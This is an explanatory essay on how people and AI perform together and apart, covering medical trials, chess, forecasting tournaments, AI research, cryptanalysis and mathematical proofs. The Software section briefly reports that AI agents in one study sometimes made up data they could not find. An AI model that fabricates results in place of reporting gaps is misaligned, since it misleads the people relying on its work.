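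The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Where people did better than AI, the pair beat both by an average of 0.46. Where AI did better, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks, including two in which the AI was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the pair's advantage over both partners on a given task may disappear as AI improves, even if the people get no worse.

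The kind of task mattered too. Pairs lost 0.27 when deciding among a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 when creating something, such as text or an image. The gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is probably real. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job.

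Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect newer experiments, all with generative AI, and found the same pattern. Across 1,955 results, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of those results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduces that shortfall to 0.20. The paper includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take months to publish, so it contains little about the newest models.

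Because so few experiments test AI alone, many reports that AI "helps" professionals show only that they do better with it than without it. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with a specialised AI model and internet search correctly diagnosed 49% of rare-disease cases, compared with 28% for doctors with only internet search. This is a large benefit for patients, but the trial compared two groups of doctors, so it could not show whether the doctors improved on the model.

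### When a human check does harm

Suppose an AI system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. A reviewer checks every answer and corrects 60 of the 100 errors, but also changes 90 correct answers to wrong ones. That leaves 900 + 60 − 90 = 870 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. The organisation would do better without the review, even though the reviewer could point to 60 real mistakes it caught.

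More generally, let p be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and w the share of its correct answers that the reviewer overturns. The accuracy of the two together is

p + c(1 − p) − wp,

so the reviewer helps only if w is less than c(1 − p)/p. As p approaches 1, there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. The table assumes that the reviewer always corrects 60% of the errors.

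| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Reviewer helps only if wrong overrides stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 6.7% of correct answers |
| 95% | 30 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 0.06% |

A reviewer who wrongly overturns 2% of correct answers improves the first two systems and harms the other two. The table also probably overstates how much the reviewer helps, because the few errors a very accurate system still makes are likely harder to spot.

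The formula counts every error equally, but in practice some errors are often worse than others. If missing a cancer is fifty times as bad as ordering an unnecessary biopsy, a reviewer who catches a few missed cancers but also raises many false alarms may be worth having even though overall accuracy falls.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 46 dermatologists each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the study's counts imply that the assistant alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The doctors avoided 31 of its 92 errors but gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the cases it had got right. They lost about 10% of its correct answers, and would have had to lose less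 than 5% to be more accurate than the assistant alone.

Showing the sources did not reliably help the doctors catch errors. When a doctor had started with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one, the doctor resisted the wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. A plausible citation may make a wrong answer harder to reject, though the numbers are small and the researchers did not experimentally vary the quality of the sources.

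Doctors can also trust AI too little. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors on difficult kidney cases and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors without AI scored 37%, doctors who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 58%, and GPT-5 alone scored 77%. Doctors with GPT-5 did worse than GPT-5 alone mostly because they ignored good advice. When the doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctor accepted the correction in only 85 of 178 cases. Doctors gave up a correct answer because of a wrong suggestion in only one of 69 cases.

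These studies used written cases, in which somebody had already chosen and recorded the relevant facts. A doctor at the bedside may notice that a patient is confused about which pills she takes, and the AI can't use that information unless the doctor enters it. The experiments gave people and the AI the same text, which removed one of the main things people might contribute.

### Learning when to trust the AI

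The experiments may also underestimate people because they give participants little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review. In a typical experiment, participants made about 30 judgements in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which were right. Only ten of the papers included any such feedback.

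With feedback, pairs did 0.12 better than the better partner, and without it they did 0.17 worse, though neither figure differs clearly from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. Those pairs did 0.30 better than the better partner with feedback and 0.31 worse without it. That makes sense, because people can't learn whether an explanation indicates a good answer unless they sometimes see the correct answer. But none of the experiments varied feedback itself, so the difference may be due to something else about the experiments that provided feedback.

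People who get feedback might also learn to defer to the AI, and copying it every time would eliminate the shortfall without improving on the AI's result. Berger and colleagues had judgement-by-judgement data for three of the studies, and found that participants moved towards a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from.

### Changing how people and AI work together

An organisation can make a reviewer useful, without improving their skill, by changing which cases they see. Take the reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and overturns 10% of correct answers. Suppose the AI system passes on only the 100 cases, out of 1,000, in which it has the lowest confidence, and half of its answers to those are wrong. The reviewer now corrects 30 errors and spoils 5 correct answers, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92.5%, instead of falling to 87% as it does when the reviewer checks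 every case. This works only if the AI system can identify the answers it is likely to get wrong. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents that operate professional software, agents that could ask a person for help rarely did so, and the option brought little benefit.

Thomas Malone, one of the researchers behind the 2024 review, argues in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that organisations should redesign the whole process, not just divide up the existing tasks.

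Two medical trials with GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, show that how doctors and AI work together can affect the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2024 trial in which doctors could use GPT-4 as they liked. They scored 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. In the trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the doctor and GPT-4 each assessed the case, and GPT-4 then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 82% if they went first and 85% if the AI did, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. AI alone scored slightly higher than either group using the new procedure, though the difference could be chance.

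Adding people can improve the result when a formula combines their answers with the AI's, so that nobody has to decide whom to trust. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined diagnoses from physicians and five language models on 2,133 cases, giving more weight to sources with better records. The combination beat individual physicians, individual models, groups of physicians and groups of models. Most of the models were better than the average physician, but physicians and models made different mistakes. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it in roughly a third of cases.

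All five models dated from early 2024 or before, and each missed the correct diagnosis in at least a third of cases. Physicians could add much less to a model that missed it in one case out of fifty. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that people and AI may share errors because they rely on the same literature, data and assumptions. A chemist who learned from the same flawed papers as the model is unlikely to catch the errors it took from them.

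### Software

Adding people has probably helped more in software than in diagnosis, at least with earlier models. *AI Agents vs Human Workers* (Harvey, 2025) describes a Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study that gave 48 people and several AI agents the same office and engineering tasks. The agents finished 88% faster, but the people succeeded more often, and the agents sometimes made up data they could not find. In one experiment, a person and an agent dividing the work matched human quality and were 69% more efficient. This fits the earlier pattern, since the people were still the stronger partner.

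In *ProSoftArena*, letting a person take over when an agent went wrong raised Qwen2.5-VL's success rate from 7% to 67% on one level of task. GPT-5, a stronger model, gained less. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports a similar benefit from human help in hacking contests. An agent's developers went back to five challenges it had failed alone, and a few well-timed hints stopped it from repeatedly retrying the same failed approach.

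Testing human help only on challenges the agent failed makes that help look better than it is. In the review example, this approach would count the 60 errors the reviewer corrected but leave out the 90 correct answers the reviewer made wrong. A fair test would also have people guide the agent through the challenges it could solve alone.

Evidence from everyday programming is harder to interpret. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined software changes proposed by a coding agent. No person intervened in 58% of cases. For most types of change, projects were more likely to accept the work when someone had intervened, but developers may intervene mainly when they already want the change.

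METR found that experienced developers took about 20% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. It began a new experiment that August, but METR (2026) reports that the new results are unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its evidence for this very weak, as Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* notes. Because the comparison is between developers with AI and developers without it, even a clear result would have measured how much AI helps people, not whether people improve on what AI does alone.

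Using AI may also make people worse at checking it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who used coding agents completed their first task more accurately but understood the code less well. In the rare-disease trial, doctors felt highly confident about 66% of their wrong diagnoses when they had the AI, compared with 27% when they had only internet search. Reviewers who understand less and feel more certain will catch fewer errors, so people could contribute less even if the AI didn't improve.

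### What happened in chess

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played the first match of "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month before. The computers stopped both players from making tactical blunders, which took away much of Kasparov's advantage.

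In 2005, eight years after Deep Blue's victory, an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed people and computers to enter in any combination. Human-computer teams beat even the strongest machines playing alone. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won the tournament, beating grandmasters who also had computers. They were unusually good at getting the programs to examine the right positions and at deciding which program's analysis to trust. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good process could beat a strong player with a worse one.

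Chess programs later became so strong that a person who overruled one was usually making a mistake, and by the late 2010s human help no longer brought a clear benefit. In 2017 AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself without studying human games, played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs, and lost none. Correspondence players, who may use computers and have days to think about each move, now draw nearly all their games at the highest level.

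The review arithmetic explains much of this history. The programs of 2005 misjudged long-term plans often enough for a skilled partner to correct more moves than they spoiled, and better programs left fewer mistakes to correct. The draws suggest another reason, which is that the best programs may already play almost perfectly, leaving little for a person or any other machine to improve. Drug designers are probably much further from the best possible drug, so people might have more to add there, but a better AI system could also outperform them by a wider margin.

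Chess also has fixed rules, a known goal and a clear result within hours, and a program can practise by playing millions of games against itself. Writing a proof that a computer can check has many of the same features. Running a hospital has almost none of them, because the manager first has to decide whether shorter waiting lists matter more than better cancer care, and may never learn how the alternative would have turned out. An AI system can't master such a job by practising against itself. But people also learn slowly from poor feedback, so a human manager won't necessarily do the job better than AI.

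### Choosing goals and working together

Much of what people already do when they work with AI agents is choose the goal and keep the agent to it. In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), software developers said they step in mainly when an agent strays from the intent, scope or direction of the task. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (2026) tested human guidance in an experiment where participants programmed by giving instructions in plain language. People gave useful high-level guidance round after round, whereas AI guidance often made the results collapse. Human-AI teams could improve when people set the direction and AI judged the results, the reverse of the usual arrangement in which AI proposes and a person checks.

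Some researchers want to build AI for this sort of partnership. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that the next important advances in coding agents will come from how they work with people rather than from what they can do alone. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose "co-improvement" in AI research as an alternative to AI that improves itself without people. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors together.

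Weston and Foerster argue that co-improvement would be faster and safer. People and AI currently have different strengths, and AI cannot yet do all the research alone. Developers have made models much better at coding by training them for it, so they could presumably do the same for collaboration, using tests of how well a model works with a researcher. People who take part in every step would also have more chances to notice that the research is heading somewhere harmful.

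The argument about speed holds only for a limited time, as Weston and Foerster come close to acknowledging. They expect AI eventually to surpass people by a large margin on every measure of task performance. After that, waiting for a person to help design each experiment would probably slow the research down. Weston and Foerster also want people to remain a necessary part of all decision-making, but by then the reason would be safety or human control rather than better research.

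A critic could add that only stating what one wants is not problem-solving. A violinist who needs hand surgery should tell the surgeon that she cares more about moving her fingers than about the scar, because the operation may otherwise go badly wrong for her. But nobody would say that she and the surgeon together are better at surgery than the surgeon alone. If people's role in science shrinks to stating preferences like hers, they will not have kept up with AI at solving problems, though they may still get what they want from it.

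The distinction is less clear when people don't yet know what they want. Residents of a city planning a new railway line may realize only after seeing several designs that they would accept a longer journey to save a park. Finding this out takes skill, and a planner who does so early improves every later design. AI could learn to take over this work, for example by interviewing residents and showing them the consequences of each choice, though the preferences it discovered would still be the residents' own.

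One way to separate the two kinds of contribution is to state the goal fully at the start and see whether human involvement still improves the result. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that combine people and agents, comes close to this with coding and research tasks whose aims the agent knows from the start. Average results improved as the human side took a larger role, although the gains may diminish at the highest levels of involvement. But the agent was GPT-4.1, a 2025 model far behind current ones.

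The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a newer case. Mathematicians had agreed on the goal since 1859, so when Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach, he was helping to solve the problem, not just specifying the goal. We can't tell how much he helped without a comparable attempt by Claude alone.

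## How have expert teams fared against AI?

In most experiments on human-AI pairs, one person answered questions in a single session. Forecasting tournaments come closer to testing AI against organised experts. Some last for months and let the experts confer, and all the questions are about future events, so nobody can look up the answers.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They think that such events involve a lot of "irreducible error", uncertainty that no amount of thinking can remove, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. For example, even a superintelligence can do no better than give a fair coin a 50%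 chance of landing heads. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

The blogger Scott Alexander usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, he admits that he has found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He treats it as a test case. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then levels off, it may also stop near the human level at research. If it keeps improving, people should expect it to surpass them at other skills too.

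### How to score a forecast

A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Easy questions produce good scores, so a fair comparison needs either the same questions for everyone or a correction for difficulty.

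The forecasting platform Metaculus compares two teams with a head-to-head score. For each yes-or-no question, it takes the probability that each team gave to the actual outcome and calculates

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave the actual outcome an 80% chance and the bots gave it 79%, the bots score about −1.3.

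### Ten professionals against ten bots

The bots in Metaculus's tournaments are AI systems that research and answer questions by themselves. Their makers, many of them hobbyists, typically take models from companies such as OpenAI, connect them to news searches and average several forecasts. In the spring 2026 tournament, from January to April, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picked for their track records, answered 99 of the same questions.

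Metaculus formed a bot team from the ten bots that did best on the other 198 questions, so that no bot could get onto the team through luck on the shared ones. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see what the professionals had said.

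The bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead could easily be luck. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. In mid-2025 the professionals had been far ahead.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Bots' probability where professionals gave 80% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
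| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The last column shows each average score as an equivalent gap on a single question. The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). The change since spring is too small to distinguish from chance.

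The professionals outperformed the bots more clearly as individuals than as a team. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and two bots narrowly beat the tenth. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team. Pooling may have helped the bots more because they had worked separately, whereas the professionals had already used one another's ideas in their individual forecasts. By summer the individual gap had narrowed too, and only four professionals beat every bot.

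Adding more bots helped only up to a point. In spring, teams of two to ten did about equally well, and larger teams did worse because each new member was a weaker forecaster. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Taking the median of a thousand mediocre forecasting agents is therefore unlikely to beat ten good ones.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest in which people and bots compete as individuals. People took the top two places in spring 2026 and a bot came third. In the summer cup, bots came first, second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot.

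These tests were live, meaning that the forecasts were made before the outcomes were known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, casts doubt on several earlier claims that AI had matched top forecasters, because researchers had tested the AI on events that were already over. A model can do well on such a test if a web search turns up an article published after the event.

### ForecastBench and its critics

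The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half its questions, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half are about regularly published figures such as share prices. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute said the results fit parity better than outperformance.

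Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this a week later. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares the latest AI with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024. The superforecasters also hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although the Good Judgment Project had found that teams outperform individuals. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the benchmark leaves out advanced ways of combining forecasts and includes only yes-or-no questions.

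The lack of teamwork is a reasonable objection to ForecastBench, but Metaculus's professionals could talk to one another and still only narrowly beat the bots. ForecastBench also gives people an advantage. As a reader noted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, it compares each AI system with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

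Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the price from ten days before forecasts are due. Forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. A system that copies a price is using the combined judgement of what may be thousands of traders.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by copying the market price. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would score about 70.9. ForecastBench's own simple AI forecasters scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it exactly. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none reliably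 beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and some relied on them. One wrote that the price of 36% seemed about right. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so both appear to have added some information beyond the price. The objection about copying therefore counts against most of the AI entries, but not especially against the top one.

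The age of the human forecasts is a bigger problem. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one forecast per question in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have since been resolved. Cassi's system answered different questions, so the benchmark compares each side with the market. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's, and Cassi's was 0.0220 better. Cassi therefore ranks first because it beat the markets of 2026 by slightly more than the superforecasters beat those of 2024.

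Market prices may have become more accurate in between, perhaps because bots now trade on them. Cassi would then have faced a harder benchmark, and the ranking would understate its ability. Superforecasters may also have improved, perhaps by using AI, in which case the ranking understates their current ability. In an experiment with 991 people, cited in *AI forecasting in 2026*, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, made human forecasters 24–28% more accurate.

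The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. That will update the human baseline, but Good Judgment expects the new baseline to become outdated in the same way unless the format changes. Good Judgment would prefer a continuous public contest in which people and AI update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions.

### Does parity support the sceptics?

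Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people has held so far, since people are still slightly ahead in the best team contest. But someone who expects AI to go far beyond the human level would also expect it to match people first. The bots improved rapidly between mid-2025 and spring 2026, which fits that expectation, but they have not clearly improved since, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's. One tournament without clear improvement is too little evidence to choose between the two views.

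A single tournament may also be too small to detect a modest lead. The spring tournament had 99 questions and a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. A true lead of two points for the bots would probably take several tournaments to detect. A ten-point lead would be much clearer, and would mean that the bots gave about an 88% probability to outcomes that the professionals gave 80%.

The professionals can also use AI models in their research, in which case their results reflect both the people and their tools. An improvement in AI might then raise both sides' accuracy without changing the gap between them. Narayanan and Kapoor would see this as support for their view, since they expect people to absorb AI as a tool. But the tournament does not show how much of the professionals' accuracy comes from the people.

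Even if AI only matched expert teams, its lower cost would change who does the work. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. Alexander paid $8 for one of its forecasts. At that price, $10,000 would buy 1,250 forecasts.

AI can have an advantage over people by covering more markets, even if its forecasts are no more accurate. A developer behind Preseen, another AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander suggests that AI is good at this partly because it can check hundreds of markets a week for mistaken prices, while a person would need hours for each one. The developer did not expect to repeat the result, because his AI had already taken the easy profits.

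People may still have an advantage on less familiar questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that about a year earlier AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think that AI is still worse than top superforecasters on these questions. Forecasts over many years are hard to test because researchers have to wait for the results.

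Forecasters have been especially bad at predicting AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem before the end of the year. The Millennium Problems are seven mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a $1 million prize.

### Choosing experiments

Research is closer than forecasting to the problem-solving that matters for recursive improvement, because forecasters don't have to make anything work. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested one of the central skills of research, deciding which experiments to run. They gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. Claude designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and Claude drew the conclusions.

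Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, so it needed roughly 100 hours of computing where the best expert needed 230. AI's efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend was steady, AI matched the best expert only in about June 2026.

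Picking the best attempt at each task sets a high standard, because the same expert is unlikely to have come first on all eight, but it is still a standard for individuals. A laboratory with 24 researchers could compare their plans before using any computing power, and might avoid wasteful experiments that even its best member would have run. *TasteVal* also covers only AI research, where experiments run on computers and give results quickly. Choosing experiments well matters in a different way in medicine, where a single trial can take three years and a thousand patients.

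In a larger experiment, AI agents organised their own research community, as the Russian technology site iXBT describes in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). Over twelve weeks from August to November 2026, nearly a thousand agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies with code and data. They criticised one another's plans, withdrew mistaken claims and started a journal whose AI reviewers reran the experiments. They also found significant errors in papers published by people.

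Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent human preprints, scoring them out of ten without knowing which were which. The agents' papers averaged higher scores for experimental rigour (9.02 to 7.00) and for how well the evidence supported the conclusions (9.32 to 7.23). The human papers averaged higher scores for novelty (7.45 to 7.05) and for the importance of the results (7.34 to 7.04).

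AI judges may favour the kind of thoroughness that AI agents are good at, so human judges could have scored the papers differently. The agents also had help from people, who chose the general directions, paid for the computing and later sorted through the papers to find the results that mattered. Within those directions, the agents often picked familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. Their papers were compared with a sample of ordinary human papers, not with the work of a team given the same twelve weeks and budget.

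### Breaking codes

Cryptographers regularly test new codes by publishing the designs and inviting everyone to attack them. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves its key strength. One researcher found the attack with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, which worked for 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

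Cryptographers usually measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of breaking it. A key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break. Halving its strength to 64 bits reduces that to about 2⁶⁴ steps, roughly 18 billion billion times fewer.

One researcher and a model therefore found something that cryptographers had missed. But the field had not searched as hard as it could have. Cryptographers who review a proposed standard usually have other jobs and other candidates to examine, so two years of occasional attention from many of them may include less sustained work on any one line of attack than it seems. The researcher and the model could also use everything that cryptographers had published about similar codes. We can't tell from one success how often the same method would work on other codes.

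The recent records for factoring RSA numbers depended less on new ideas. RSA is a widely used encryption method, and an attacker can break it by finding the two prime numbers whose product forms the public key. Researchers measure progress on a set of challenge numbers. A six-person academic team set a record of 829 bits in 2020, which stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's Devin agent. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude.

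PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) explains that the AI agents adapted existing open-source software for graphics processors, then ran it on otherwise idle machines. By the usual formula for the number field sieve, the standard method for numbers this large, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. Part of the gain came from six years of hardware improvements and access to a lot of hardware. The agents did difficult engineering quickly, which let one person do what had previously taken a team.

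Weis said many organisations with large collections of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. The same formula suggests this would take about thirty times as much work as his record. Other cryptographers could probably have adapted the software without AI if they had made it a priority. The case therefore suggests that AI makes skilled people more productive, but it is weaker evidence that AI can solve problems the field cannot.

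### Two famous proofs

In mathematics, AI has succeeded at problems that mathematicians had studied extensively. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the pure form of the theory, without matter particles, is well defined. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that this is half of a Millennium Problem. The other half, which concerns the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

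A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also say that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. This matters for comparing the AI with human experts, because the AI may have completed a proof that mathematicians had nearly finished, or it may have gone much further than they had, using only their general methods. Either way, it took a step that no one in the field had managed.

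A mathematician steered Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis. Although the result seems an even clearer defeat for the field, a historian could reasonably describe it as number theorists solving their own problem with better tools.

Famous open problems are also a biased sample, because they include only problems that people have failed to solve. The sample leaves out problems that mathematicians solved last year and that AI might have failed to solve. A test on new problems avoids part of this bias. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the best AI model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen mathematical problems. That fell short of what top mathematicians could do.

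The bias does not explain why so many open problems were solved at once. Mathematicians had the same list of problems in 2025 and solved few of them. The First Proof result is weak evidence that people still lead, because it came from models five months older than the one behind the Riemann proof. The best conclusion is that AI working with a few experts can now solve some problems that the whole field had failed to solve, though nobody has compared the field with AI on a fair sample of problems.

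### Where paid professionals still lead

AI does worse on ordinary commercial work than its mathematical results might suggest. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which judges rate its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

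The best model produced worse work than a single freelancer on nearly six projects in ten, even though it had probably learned more than the freelancer about almost any of the subjects involved. The results probably differ from those in mathematics because an agent can check a proof step by step and try again, but has no automatic way to check whether a client will find a design ugly or a video badly paced. A project can also fail because of one broken file, however good the rest is.

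A score of 41.3% is closer to parity than it sounds, however. A second, equally skilled freelancer who did the same projects would have an expected score of only 50%, assuming no ties and unbiased judges. The index also compares agents with individuals. A design agency that assigned an artist, an editor and a project manager to each job might set a much higher standard, though it would also charge more.

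### A contest with a large organisation

None of these contests tested AI against a large, well-funded organisation that used current tools over several months. Metaculus's team of professionals had only ten members. In the cases of HAWK and the mathematical problems, AI competed with whole fields, but nobody directed those fields or gave them a deadline. Anthropic is a large organisation that uses the latest AI, but METR compared its progress with its own past, not with what AI could have achieved alone.

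A fair contest might give a company of a thousand researchers and a group of AI agents the same problem, such as finding a better battery material. Both sides would have six months, the same budget and the same laboratory services. The company could use any AI available, but its staff would make the main decisions. The agents would have to choose their own approach, and laboratory workers would only carry out their instructions. The organisers would need several problems and several teams, because a single win could be luck.

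Such a contest would be expensive. If each researcher cost $300,000 a year, the company would spend $150 million on staff in six months. A company also has little reason to let outsiders measure whether it needs its researchers, and it would want to keep any useful discoveries to itself. Forecasting is much cheaper to test because the same event can be used to score everyone's forecast.

The AI side would also be much stronger than in the contests held so far. According to Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building the bot that won the summer Metaculus Cup. The attack on HAWK cost about $100,000, so $150 million would pay for about 1,500 efforts of that size. Existing tests leave out most of what a large organisation can do and most of what AI could do with the same budget.

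## What would hold back any problem-solver, human or machine?

How far AI can pull ahead on a task depends partly on headroom, the gap between the best performance so far and the best possible. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, so even $150 million worth of AI agents could not beat a careful child, who can always force a draw. Grace guesses that the tasks that matter have a lot of headroom, but she thinks this is far from obvious.

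### Tasks with little headroom

People already do some tasks about as well as anything could. No machine can solve a Rubik's cube much more reliably than a good human solver. Grace suggests that today's forks may provide 95% of the value that any fork could. AI might improve them twice as fast as human designers do, but even a perfect fork would be only about 5% better.

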